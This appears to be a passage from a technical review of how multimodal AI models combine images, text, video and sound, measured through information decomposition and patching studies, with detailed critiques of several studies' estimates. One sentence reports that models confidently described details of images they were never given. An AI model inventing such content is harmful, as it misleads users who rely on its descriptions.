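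This need not conflict with Proca and colleagues' finding that synergy rises with learning, because they measured information about the next layer, while Ehrlich and colleagues measured information about the label. When a network judges whether a photograph and a caption disagree, neither input is useful alone. Once a single neuron has computed the answer, that neuron is enough to give the label, and C can be 1. A network that has combined its inputs can therefore have low complexity in a late layer, possibly because it has combined them.

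When Ehrlich and colleagues assigned random labels to the digits, so that the network could only memorise them, complexity peaked at around epoch 200. It then fell for the training images but stayed much higher for the test images. Ehrlich and colleagues also warn against analysing only pairs of neurons, because early in training a lot of the information requires larger groups. That warning applies to most of Proca and colleagues' measurements, although they found similar trends when they used whole layers as sources.

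### Ten ways to combine two inputs

Liang and colleagues compared network designs instead of neurons. They trained ten designs on the artificial datasets they had used to test their estimators, then decomposed each network's outputs. The table shows the results for the dataset meant to contain only synergy, in which the label depends on features from both sources.

| Design | How it combines the inputs | Synergy (bits) | Accuracy |
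|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | Joins both inputs into one list at the start | 0.29 | 72% |
| Additive | Averages two separate predictions | 0.13 | 56% |
| Agreement | Same, with a penalty if the predictions differ | 0.09 | 66% |
| Alignment | Same, with a reward for similar features | 0.08 | 63% |
| Element-wise | Multiplies matching features | 0.14 | 66% |
| Tensor | Multiplies all pairs of features | 0.33 | 74% |
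| Multiplicative | Multiplies features using learned weights | 0.12 | 65% |
| Transformer | Uses attention between the inputs | 0.29 | 72% |
| Lower-order | Adds separate terms for each input to the products | 0.31 | 73% |
| Reconstruction | Also learns to rebuild both inputs | 0.32 | 74% |

The paper's main text and appendix differ on which designs produced the first four results. The table follows the appendix, which is more plausible because early fusion, the most general of the four designs, has the better result there.

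Multiplying features was not enough to produce much synergy. Two of the designs that multiply produced about as little synergy as the additive ones, while early fusion produced more without any built-in multiplication. The additive designs also produced some synergy, as expected, since a sum can have synergy without an interaction.

Poor training may explain some of these differences. On a dataset where only the first source mattered, the additive design reached 61% accuracy and the version with the agreement penalty reached 38%, which is worse than guessing. Either design could have done well by ignoring the second source, although the penalty discourages this.

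Averaged over the ten designs, the networks' answers contained 0.41 bits of redundancy on the dataset designed for redundancy, 0.37 bits of unique information on those designed for unique information, and 0.21 bits of synergy on the one designed for synergy. Liang and colleagues conclude that synergy is the hardest to capture. Average accuracy only partly supports this, because it was 68% for both synergy and unique information and 73% for redundancy. The synergy dataset may also contain some real redundancy, which would lower the synergy figure without any failure by the network. The tensor design's answers, for instance, had 0.15 bits of redundancy on that dataset.

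Liang and colleagues then asked whether a network is more accurate when the types of information in its answers match those in the dataset. For each type, they multiplied its share in the dataset by its amount in the network's answers, then added the products. Across the ten datasets, this agreement score had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy.

However, the score also increases when a network has more information of any kind. Suppose a dataset's information is 25% redundant and 75% synergistic. A network with 0.1 bits of redundancy and 0.3 bits of synergy matches this mix exactly and scores 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.25. A network with 0.4 bits of each matches less well but scores 0.4. Since Liang and colleagues found that the total amount of information alone is a good indicator of accuracy, the correlation doesn't show that the match itself matters.

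### What carries over to large models?

Relative source variance only requires running the network on recombined inputs, so it works for a network of any size, with the same limits. Representational complexity is much harder to scale up. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that grouping neurons still gives a lower and an upper bound, but the bounds differ by a factor equal to the group size. For a layer of 5,000 neurons split into five groups of 1,000, the upper bound would be 1,000 times the lower one. Proca and colleagues caution that their networks are tiny by current standards and leave tests of larger ones to future work.

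In small experiments on critical periods, greater depth made early disturbances more harmful, which would be a problem for large models, but more data made them less harmful. In one experiment by Kleinman and colleagues, deep linear networks first trained on a complex table, then had to fill in missing entries in a simpler table of 10,000 numbers. A long first phase permanently worsened the results when 2,000 entries were known, but made no difference when 3,000 or 4,000 were.

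In their earlier paper, Kleinman and colleagues recommended training on all modalities from the start, because parts trained separately might never learn to extract synergistic information. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) compared joint and separate training at a much larger scale, using one trillion tokens (small pieces of data). Half of the training was on language, a quarter on understanding images and a quarter on generating them. When these were three separate stages, all six possible orders did worse on visual tasks than joint training. Mixing in 12.5% of earlier material helped slightly, but results were still far below those of joint training.

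This fits the recommendation, but the models may have lost earlier skills during later stages. Kleinman and colleagues' networks didn't recover even after a long period of normal training following the disturbance. A closer test for large models would add joint training after the separate stages, then use recombined inputs to check whether interactions are still missing.

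## Do large multimodal models combine what they see, hear and read?

Large models combine images with text on at least some tasks, since they do well on questions that neither input can answer alone. It is harder to say how much of their behaviour depends on this. Xiu and colleagues and Fang and colleagues tried to measure it by decomposing the models' answers. Both found a lot of synergy between images and text in some model families, and Fang and colleagues found little between video and sound. But their method can count an image's unique information as synergy and can miss cases where the image determines the answer.

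### The answers of 26 vision-language models

Xiu and colleagues studied 26 models from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The target was the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question. For each of four benchmarks, they took these steps:

1. Run the model on each image and question, and record the probability of each answer option.
2. Run it again with noise in place of the text, and once more with noise in place of the image. The noise matches the average and spread of the model's real embeddings, the vectors into which it converts its inputs.
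3. If the options together score less than 0.3 in any run, replace that prediction with equal probabilities. The model was then mostly expecting to write something else.
4. Average the image's embeddings into one vector, X1, and the text's embeddings into another, X2.
5. Give the two vectors and the three predictions to BATCH, which learns the pairing on three quarters of the questions and calculates the split on the rest.

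Most of the information was either synergistic or unique to the text. Synergy was high on MMBench and POPE. On Reefknot and PMC-VQA, synergy was much lower, information unique to the text dominated, and accuracy was typically 20% to 30% lower. The table shows rank correlations across the 26 models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Synergy and accuracy | Text-unique information and accuracy | Synergy and loss from removing the image |
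|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | General visual reasoning | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE | Whether an object is in the image | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | Relations between objects | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | Medical images | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Xiu and colleagues call the first two tasks "synergy-driven" and the other two "knowledge-driven", because they think the other two depend on what the language part of the model already knows. But the calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so a model that guesses from the wording of a question has just as much text-unique information as one that knows the answer.

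The link between synergy and accuracy doesn't depend on how synergy is defined. Interaction information, R − S, can be computed without defining synergy, and its correlation with accuracy was about as strong, at −0.76 on MMBench and −0.70 on POPE. But part of the link may reflect how well models follow instructions. Xiu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model's output began with the right letter. Some older models tended to write full sentences instead, which lowers their accuracy and can trigger the rule in step 3.

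Synergy differed a lot between model families. On MMBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 1.11 bits of synergy and Gemma3-4B only 0.17. Size doesn't explain this, since Cambrian-34B had 0.63 bits and Qwen2.5-VL-72B had 1.09. The Qwen and InternVL families had relatively high synergy in both groups of tasks, while Gemma3 and Cambrian relied more on text-unique information.

Within a family, larger models usually had a higher share of synergy. Xiu and colleagues compared three sizes in each of five families on MMBench and POPE, which gives ten steps up in size. The share of synergy rose in nine of them, and so did accuracy. The share of text-unique information fell in six. Across the ten steps, the changes in accuracy and in synergy's share had a rank correlation of 0.65. But from 3 to 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL became 1.3 points more accurate while its share of synergy fell by 6.3 points.

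### When does synergy appear in training?

Xiu and colleagues also retrained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, and decomposed their answers at eight points during training. The first stage of training adjusts only the component that converts image features into vectors the language model can process. The second stage, visual instruction tuning, also trains the language model, using instructions and questions about images.

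All four parts stayed close to zero in the first stage. Synergy and text-unique information both rose in the second stage. The 7-billion-parameter model gained mostly synergy, while the 13-billion-parameter model gained mostly text-unique information. Xiu and colleagues conclude that the models learn to combine images and text during instruction tuning.

A simpler explanation for at least some of the rise is that the models were learning to answer with a letter. Text-unique information was also near zero in the first stage, even though the language model could already read the questions. If the models were not yet answering with a letter, the rule in step 3 would set every prediction to equal probabilities and all four parts to about zero. Checking how much probability the models gave to the options at each point in training could separate the two explanations.

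### What counts as synergy in these studies?

When Xiu and colleagues replaced the text with noise, they removed the question, the answer options and the instruction to answer with a letter, so a model couldn't work out from the image alone that it should answer "B". In one published example about the relation between a car and a window, all four models gave each option 25% when they had only the image.

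If the image alone gives no information about the answer, then R and U1 must both be zero, because they add up to I(X1;Y). That leaves

S = I(X1,X2;Y) − I(X2;Y)

Everything the image adds to the text therefore counts as synergy. This is true under any definition without negative parts.

This method can mistake unique information for synergy. Suppose a network has to name an animal from a photograph and its age from a caption, as in the earlier task, and the options are always "A: young cat, B: old cat, C: young dog, D: old dog". The network can answer by adding a score from the photograph to a score from the caption. Each then provides 1 bit of unique information, and there is no synergy. But if we replace all the text, including the options, with noise, the network gives all four letters the same probability. The photograph now seems to provide nothing on its own, so the method reports its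 unique bit as synergy. High synergy in these studies could therefore come from adding separate scores.

The formula also explains why synergy closely follows the loss from removing the image. That loss measures U1 + S, and U1 is close to zero here, so the two tests measure nearly the same thing. The correlation of 0.81 on MMBench confirms that the estimate reflects reliance on the image, but it isn't independent evidence that the model combines the image with the text.

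### Robust, or indifferent to the features?

Xiu and colleagues tested whether their results depend on how they summarise the embeddings. They replaced the average with either the last vector or the largest value in each position. On MMBench, the synergy of both Qwen2.5-VL models stayed the same to three decimals, at 1.112 and 1.088 bits, and that of Gemma3-4B varied only between 0.167 and 0.173 bits. On PMC-VQA, text-unique information didn't change for any of the four models tested. They take this stability as a sign that the method is robust.

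A more likely reason is that the estimate hardly uses the embeddings. According to Xiu and colleagues' slides, BATCH receives only the two average vectors and the three predictions. It uses the vectors only to search for the pairing with the least joint information, I_q, which is at least the larger of I(X1;Y) and I(X2;Y) and at most their sum. If I(X1;Y) is zero, both limits equal I(X2;Y), so the vectors can't change the result. Random vectors would then give the same synergy, which would be easy to test.

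### Confidence without the image

The masked runs can also cause the opposite error. In an example from Xiu and colleagues, Gemma3 was asked a question about a map of Massachusetts. It strongly favoured Vermont from the text alone but answered correctly with the image. The image determined the answer, yet the reported synergy was zero. Xiu and colleagues interpret this as the model using the image to override the text instead of combining the two.

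The formula suggests another reading. Fang and colleagues, who used the same estimator, calculate the information from the text as the average of

Σ p(y|x2) log2 [p(y|x2)/p(y)]

Here p(y|x2) is the prediction from the masked run and p(y) is the average prediction from the full runs. The result is large whenever the masked run gives a confident prediction, whether or not the model gives the same answer when the image is included. If a model assigns 97% probability to Vermont without the map and 97% to Massachusetts with it, and both answers are equally common overall, the two runs have the same amount of information and the difference is zero.

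In an extreme case, a model is always certain of its answer, with or without the image, and picks each of four options equally often, but its answers without the image are unrelated to its answers with it. The method would still yield 2 bits of text-unique information and no synergy. Gemma3's low synergy may therefore partly reflect how confident it stays when the image is missing. Comparing how often each model changes its answer when the image is removed would show whether Gemma3 uses images less than Qwen2.5-VL does.

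Stronger models often show such confidence too. Asadi and colleagues asked models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images that the researchers had not provided. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time.

*Quantifying Modality Contributions*, which measures each modality's share, decomposes a model's internal embeddings, so it doesn't have to run the model on masked inputs. It reports low synergy across six vision-language models and six benchmarks. This doesn't contradict the high synergy that Xiu and colleagues report, because the two studies decompose different variables.

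### A check on 20 models

Fang and colleagues applied nearly the same method to 20 vision-language models and added two benchmarks. MMStar fell into the high-synergy group with MMBench and POPE, and MMMU fell into the other group. Their figures are very close to the earlier ones. On MMBench, for example, synergy was 1.10 bits for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.17 bits for Gemma3-4B.

Models with higher synergy again tended to lose more when the image was removed, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 or more on all three high-synergy benchmarks. On MMBench, the correlation calculated from Fang and colleagues' table is 0.86. It is still 0.70 without Gemma3 and Cambrian, so the difference between those two families and the rest doesn't fully explain it.

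Some of the totals are impossibly high. The answers to POPE's yes-or-no questions have an entropy of at most 1 bit, but 16 of its 20 totals exceed that, reaching 1.38 bits for Gemma3-12B. On the other five benchmarks, only one of 100 totals exceeds the 2-bit maximum for four options, by 0.02 bits.

The redundancy on POPE is also doubtful. Fang and colleagues report 0.18 to 0.42 bits, and Xiu and colleagues, who found redundancy there too, suggest that seeing an object and reading its name can each confirm that it is present. But answering the question requires both the name, to know which object to look for, and the image, to check whether it is there. A bias toward "yes" could produce the same figures. If both masked runs always gave "yes" a probability of 80%, while the full model said "yes" half the time, the formula would give 0.28 bits for each input, all of it redundant, even though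 a prediction that never changes carries no information.

Fang and colleagues' accuracies without images also conflict with other work. They report 73% to 84% on POPE, where Lan and colleagues found seven models close to chance. On MMStar they report 37% to 56%, whereas Brown and colleagues measured 24% for Qwen2-7B, which is about chance. If the higher figures are wrong, the models depend on images more than the table suggests.

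The models' accuracy on POPE with images is better evidence that they combine inputs than any of these estimates. Neither the image nor the question alone is much help in answering, yet all 20 models scored between 79% and 90%. Even Gemma3-4B reached 82%, which is hard to explain unless it matches the object in the question with the image.

### Video and sound

A model that receives video, sound and a question has three sources, which would require 18 parts. Fang and colleagues instead keep the question fixed and split the information that the video V and the audio A add to it:

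I(V,A;Y|T) = U_video + U_audio + R + S

Here T is the question. Three models were tested on MUSIC-AVQA, a set of questions about videos of musical performances. The test used 1,800 questions that mainly need sound, 1,800 that mainly need video and 1,800 that need both. Amounts of information are in bits.

| Model | Questions | Unique to video | Unique to audio | Synergy | Accuracy | Accuracy without audio |
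|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Audio | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 55.2% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Video | 1.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Both | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 62.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Both | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| VITA-1.5 7B | Both | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 57.8% | 56.2% |

Redundancy was at most 0.005 bits. Even on questions designed to require both video and sound, synergy made up only 10% to 13% of the total, which Fang and colleagues call a "sensory synergy bottleneck".

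A model can combine the video with the question even when synergy between video and sound is low. In the earlier example, where the question asks whether the dog or the cat in a photograph is asleep, half a bit is unique to the photograph and half a bit is synergistic. Once we fix the question, the photograph provides the whole bit by itself, so all of it becomes unique to the photograph.

The low synergy may also come from the questions. Removing the sound lowered the three models' scores by only 1.6 to 4 points on the questions meant to need both sound and video. The models can use sound, since removing it lowered their scores on the audio questions by 13 to 26 points. Either they fail to combine it with the video, or the video alone is often enough to answer the questions meant to need both.

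The masked runs probably bias this result in the opposite direction from the image-and-text studies. In those studies, removing the text also removed the answer options, which made the image look uninformative alone. Here the question and options remain, so a model can still answer confidently when one stream is noise. That confidence counts as unique information and leaves less to count as synergy, so the amounts of synergy in the two settings are not comparable. All three totals for the questions that need both streams are also above 2 bits, the highest being 2.39, although Fang and colleagues' prompts offer only two or four options.

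Their shuffling test avoids noise by giving the model the video or the soundtrack from a different example, with everything else unchanged. Accuracy fell much more with the wrong video than with the wrong sound, even on questions meant to need both. This supports the finding that the models rely more on video, but each drop reflects the loss of both unique and synergistic information.

Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, reached a similar conclusion by examining the internals of an audio-visual model. The model represented sounds in detail, but this information had little effect on its answers when sound and picture conflicted. They attribute the imbalance to training, because the model's responses to audio closely matched those of the vision-language model it was built from.

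Fang and colleagues also changed the question while keeping the video and sound the same. When they replaced a question about whether the violin was playing the high pitch with one about which instrument was playing, synergy fell in the later layers, where most of it appears. We would expect this if the model combines video and sound when a question requires it. But the new question also has different possible answers, which alone can change the amount of information. A cleaner test would compare two questions with the same possible answers.

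### What about newer models?

The models in both studies have openly available weights and date from 2023 to 2025, with Qwen3-VL among the most recent. No published decomposition of this kind covers the leading proprietary models. The method replaces a model's embeddings with noise, and companies that offer their models only through an online interface don't usually provide the access this requires.

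Researchers have mostly tested proprietary models by removing images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a test of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions. At least one model answered correctly without the image for 46% of the questions. A typical model may have answered fewer, because five models have five chances to guess right and nearly half the questions were multiple-choice.

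The result of removing the image depends heavily on the questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered only 1% to 9% of questions correctly without the image. A model that does well on such questions must use the image, but removing the image doesn't show whether the model combines it with the question or adds separate scores for each.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, used a method that doesn't need access to embeddings. They gave proprietary and open models the image alone, the text alone, both or neither, and recorded which answers were right. They also had people judge whether each of 3,000 questions could be answered from the image, from the text, from either one or only from both.

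LSMI, the estimator that gives a split for each example, picked the same category as people for 35% of questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. A method based only on the models' answers did much better, matching people on 56%, and Zhang and colleagues' combination of the two reached 61%. However, Zhang and colleagues note that when models understand molecular diagrams poorly, the answer-based method can make a question seem more synergistic than it is.

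This method classifies questions but doesn't test whether a model computes an interaction. To test that in a proprietary model, researchers could show it each image with many different questions that share the same answer options, as in EMAP. If the company doesn't provide answer probabilities, researchers could estimate them by asking each question repeatedly. They could also use the same data to calculate the average answer for each image and each question, and these averages could replace the masked runs.

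Neither study covers longer answers. Both had models reply with a single letter, and their estimates require a fixed set of possible answers. A model that first describes an image in writing turns visual information into text, then uses that text to choose an answer. Splitting the information between the original image and question can't show at which of these steps the model combined them.

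## Where inside a large model are image and text combined?

Experiments that interfere with a model's internal states suggest that vision-language models combine image and question mainly in the middle layers, often at the positions of the question's words. Layer-by-layer decompositions are harder to interpret. Two 2026 studies decompose the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, but one finds that synergy jumps at the last layer and the other finds very little there. Much of this conflict comes from their different choices of sources.

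A vision-language model of this kind turns the image into a series of vectors and places them before the vectors for the question. Each layer updates the vector at every position, but only attention moves information between positions. Each position computes a query, a key and a value, and takes in most from the values of positions whose keys match its query. A causal mask limits this to earlier positions, so image positions can't use text that comes later, as *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out. The image vectors are therefore the same in every layer whatever the question is, and the model has to combine image and text at the question's positions or at the last position, where it produces the answer.

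### Two decompositions of one model

Xiu and colleagues use the model's image and text inputs as the sources at every layer. They get each layer's target with the logit lens, which converts that layer's state into word probabilities using the step the model normally applies only to its last layer. This shows what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, synergy rises and falls in the later layers, then jumps at the last one. Text-unique information rises to a plateau, then drops at the last layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, synergy also jumps and text-unique information drops at the end, but in InternVL3-2B text-unique information keeps rising through the last layer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, the logit lens produced no meaningful answers at intermediate layers. Fang and colleagues found a similar late rise in synergy on two other benchmarks, MMStar and MMMU.

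Wu and colleagues instead use each layer's own states at the image's and question's positions as the sources. They report that about 82% of the information in the last layer is unique to the question's positions. Synergy averages 1.28 of 22.28 bits in their table, or about 6%. The figure in their abstract is below 2%, but the shares for the six tasks range from 2.5% to 11%. They conclude that the model mostly translates visual evidence into language representations instead of fusing the two.

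The studies also differ in other ways:

| | Xiu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Image and text as they enter the model | States at the image's and question's positions in each layer |
| Target | The answer read from each layer | The correct label, or the model's score for it |
| Tasks | General and medical multiple-choice questions (MMBench, PMC-VQA) | Six types of question from GQA that the models answer correctly |
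| Definition | Bertschinger | Smaller of the two |
| Estimator | BATCH, with masked runs | Normalising flows and a Gaussian formula |

### "Unique to the text stream" does not mean "from the text"

The two choices of sources can give opposite results even with the same task, the same definition and a perfect estimator. Suppose a model has to say whether a photograph and a caption disagree about an animal (XOR). At first, the image positions encode which animal is in the photograph, and the text positions encode which animal is in the caption. An early layer then compares them and writes the result at the text positions. The table shows the information about the correct answer, in bits.

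| Sources | R | Unique to image | Unique to text | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and caption as inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| States before the comparison | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| States after the comparison | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| States if the layer only copies the photographed animal to the text positions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The inputs are fully synergistic throughout, so the caption alone gives no information about the answer. But once the text positions hold the result, they are enough to give the answer, and the whole bit becomes unique to the text stream. A late layer can therefore have a high share of language-unique information even when the model has fully fused its inputs.

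It doesn't prove fusion either, because the decomposition is the same in the last row, where the text positions hold both animals but the model hasn't compared them yet. A model could also compare them at the last position, which belongs to neither stream. The image and text states would then remain synergistic in every layer, even though the model had combined them.

### Can the reported amounts be right?

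The different sources could explain the conflict, but Wu and colleagues' estimates also have problems. In the main text, the target is the correct label. One task, LogicalObj, appears to consist of yes-or-no questions, so its total can't exceed 1 bit, but they report 13.62 bits. The other five totals, from 19 to 32 bits, are also impossible if the target is a label. Wu and colleagues kept at least 900 questions per task, and the answers to 1,000 questions would have an entropy of only about 10 bits even if every answer were different.

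In the appendix, the target is the logit of the correct answer, the score that the model converts into a probability. This score is continuous, so it has no such limit. However, under a Gaussian model, 22.28 bits would mean that the averaged states predict the score with an error of about one five-millionth of its usual spread. With 64 features per stream and 900 examples, chance correlations would produce only about 0.1 bits, far too little to explain this result.

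The normalising flows are a more likely cause. Zhao and colleagues' proof that flows preserve the split requires a separate flow for each variable. Wu and colleagues' appendix describes flows that take in one stream and the target together, which can add shared information that wasn't in the data. For example, let X and Y be two independent standard normal numbers. If we replace Y with X + 0.001·Y, we can still recover Y from the pair, but the new number is almost identical to X, so the Gaussian formula gives about 10 bits of shared information instead of 0.

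The split is also inconsistent with the "smaller of the two" rule that Wu and colleagues say they used. Under that rule, the weaker stream has no unique information, but in five of the six tasks both streams have some. Averaging over several runs could produce this only if the image stream was the stronger one in some of them, which seems unlikely because its total averages 2.95 bits and the question stream's averages 19.6.

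Applying the rule to the published totals moves the image's unique information into redundancy and raises synergy by the same amount. Average synergy rises from 1.28 to 2.68 bits, which is 12% of the total. For ChooseCat, where the model chooses which of two categories fits, synergy reaches 28%.

Wu and colleagues describe their values as proxies and advise caution about the absolute amounts, but consider the trends robust. They found nearly the same trends in LLaVA-1.6-7B, with correlations across layers of about 0.96. This agreement shows that the procedure is consistent, but an error in the estimator would affect both models in the same way.

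### Blocking attention from the question to the image

Wu and colleagues tested their account by preventing the question's positions in LLaVA-1.6-7B from attending to the image's positions in any layer. They predicted that visual information would stay at the image's positions, which would increase image-unique information, synergy and the total. All three rose in only two of the six tasks.

If the language-unique information in late layers is mostly translated visual evidence, blocking the translation should remove most of it. This also follows from their account, though they didn't list it as a prediction. In the XOR example with the translation blocked, the text positions would hold only the caption's animal, and the bit of language-unique information would turn back into synergy. The table shows the results at the last layer, in bits.

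| Task | Language-unique, normal | Language-unique, blocked | Synergy, normal | Synergy, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a spatial relation | 21.48 | 23.14 | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| Logical question about objects | 14.09 | 14.63 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Open question about an attribute | 27.98 | 30.63 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Compare two objects | 23.23 | 23.14 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Choose an attribute | 13.73 | 13.27 | 1.85 | 1.76 |
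| Choose a category | 14.17 | 13.79 | 3.50 | 3.37 |

Language-unique information rose in three tasks and fell by at most 3.3% in the others. Wu and colleagues attribute the increases to later layers compensating for the block. But later layers can't recover visual information that never reached the question's positions, though some of it may have arrived indirectly, through positions between the image and the question that the block didn't cover.

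Language-unique information could also rise because of the choice of target. If the target is the model's own score, blocking changes the target too. A model that can no longer use the image properly may rely more on the question, which makes its score easier to predict from the question's states. The rise would then not be evidence that the information had come from the image in the normal model.

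The same kind of block has a large effect on a model's answers. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) used six types of GQA question with the same names as Wu and colleagues' tasks. They blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer fell. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking attention from the question to the image in the first few layers reduced this probability by about 60% on average. Wu and colleagues' block in every layer changed their information totals by between −2% and +10%. The two studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that Wu and colleagues' estimates hardly respond to the loss of visual information.

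Zhang and colleagues found a second, smaller drop around the tenth of the model's 40 layers, averaging 21% in four of the six tasks. Blocking image patches without the objects named in the question caused most of the first drop, and blocking patches with those objects caused most of the second. They conclude that the model first transfers general information about the image to the question's positions, then details relevant to the question.

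That second transfer is an interaction if the question determines which details the model transfers. The test doesn't quite prove that it does, because a model that copied every patch regardless of the question would also need the patches with the relevant objects.

Blocking the last position's attention to the image had little effect in five tasks and a slight effect in the sixth, whereas blocking its attention to the question in the middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30%. This supports Wu and colleagues' broad claim that visual information reaches the answer through the question's positions. The timing they report is harder to explain, because language-unique information surges only from about layer 19 of 32, well after the layers in which Zhang and colleagues found most of the transfer. The surge may reflect a change in how the states encode information, which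 can make that information easier to detect with a Gaussian formula.

### Does the last layer fuse the inputs?

Xiu and colleagues interpret the final jump in synergy as a decisive fusion of image and text, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the fusion happens earlier. When they applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5-13B, the probability of the correct answer rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle layers, just after the visual information had reached the question.

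The model first favoured the answer in lowercase, but in later layers the probability of that version fell almost to zero and the capitalised version replaced it. Late layers can therefore change the form of an answer the model has already worked out. Xiu and colleagues' method uses only the probabilities of the listed options and treats a layer as uninformative if these are too low. Synergy may then seem to appear late simply because the answer takes its final form late.

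The masked runs could also produce the final jump in synergy. In this method, synergy is roughly the information from the full run minus that from the text-only run. Suppose the full run gives 1.2 bits in each of the last two layers, while the text-only run gives 0.9 bits in the second-to-last layer and 0.4 bits in the last. Synergy then jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 bits and text-unique information falls by half a bit, even though the full run's information stays the same. This matches the pattern Xiu and colleagues found. Plotting the full run's information separately would show whether it also increases at the last layer.

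### Two routes from the image to the answer

Blocking a connection shows whether a model can manage without it, but the model may switch to a route that it doesn't normally use. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, therefore relied mainly on activation patching, which copies states from one run of a model into another:

1. Choose two images for which the same question has different answers.
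2. Run the model on the second image and save its states.
3. Run the model on the first image, but replace the states at the text positions with the saved ones.
4. Check which image the answer fits.

If the answer follows the second image, the model gets its visual information from the text positions, but if it still follows the first, the model reads the image positions directly. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B's answer followed the text positions when Salazar and colleagues replaced them in every layer.

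| Task | Simple coloured shapes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Say where an object is in the image | 0% | 89.9% |

The route through the text dominates when the model needs the question to find the relevant part of the image. Each artificial image in the last task contains only one shape, so the model can find its position without knowing which shape the question names. A natural image usually contains several objects, so the model must first find the one the question asks about. Salazar and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the switch.

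The model also relied more on the text route to name an object when the prompt listed the possible answers to compare with the image. These results fit the idea that the model matches image and question at the text positions. However, patching shows only where the information is, and the model could have copied it there without combining it with anything.

When Salazar and colleagues disrupted the direct route, the models switched to the text route and still did the tasks well. Blocking the direct route could therefore make it seem unimportant, even for a task that normally uses it. This may help explain why earlier blocking studies disagreed about which route is the main one. Salazar and colleagues confirmed their main findings in other models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B.

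*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) seems to contradict the text route. It reports patching tests on nine models, using images that conflict with what language makes likely. Replacing the states at the text positions changed at most 2% of answers, while replacing those at the image positions had most of the effect of replacing the states at all positions. In Qwen2-VL, replacing the image-position states had only 70% of that effect, which suggests that some visual information had moved to the text positions.

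But these tests patched each model at only one layer, so they can't show which route the information takes after that layer. In Salazar and colleagues' spatial tasks, the image positions also have most of the effect in early layers, before the information moves to the text.

### Video, sound and the question

Models that also process sound seem to use the question's positions in a similar way. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) blocked attention in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. Performance fell sharply on all tasks when the question could not attend to video and sound in the middle layers, but barely changed when the last position could not attend to them. For recognising speech and identifying speakers, information also had to flow from the video's positions to the sound's positions, while the opposite direction mattered less. The model may therefore combine some video and sound information before either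 reaches the question's words, although this test could also miss a route that the model normally uses but can replace.

Fang and colleagues decomposed answers layer by layer in the same Qwen model, in its 7-billion-parameter version and in VITA-1.5. Information unique to the video appeared first and rose most steeply. Synergy between video and sound, and information unique to the sound, became prominent only later. The rise was earlier and steeper in VITA-1.5 than in the Qwen models, but all three showed the same order, which Fang and colleagues call a visual-first pattern.

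This analysis used questions meant to need both video and sound, but the models could mostly answer them without the sound, so it is less surprising that video affected the answer earlier. Repeating the analysis on questions about sound alone would show whether the models always process video first or reach an answer sooner from whichever input is more useful. As in the image-and-text studies, the method detects information only once it affects the answer, so it can't show when video and sound first exchange information.

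### Separate circuits for images and text

Another way to find where a model combines images and text is to compare how it handles the same task in each form. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, gave three models five such tasks. In one, the model answers the same question about how many objects of a given kind appear in either a picture or a list of words.

For each version, they looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and neurons that can reproduce most of the model's performance. They estimated how much each component affects the answer, kept the most important ones, and replaced the others' activity with activity from a different prompt. They chose the smallest circuit that preserved over 80% of the original effect. On average, this circuit contained 7% of components for text and 15% for images, and the two circuits shared only 18% of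 their components.

Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts of the circuits. The parts at the question's positions and the last position were largely interchangeable, even though their components were mostly different. Swapping the parts that process the picture or the list reduced performance to the level of random components. So the models process images and text differently at first, then use equivalent steps to relate either one to the question.

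Low overlap between the circuits doesn't mean that a model keeps image and text apart. Both versions include a written question, so even the image circuit has to relate the picture to text.

The timing of these steps may explain why models do worse on the image versions. States at the image's positions gradually become more similar to those for the matching text, but mostly in later layers, after the information has moved to the question's positions. Nikankin and colleagues copied these later image states back into earlier layers and ran the model again. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap with text. The same procedure usually helped less on text, so the extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

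### How attention heads match words with parts of an image

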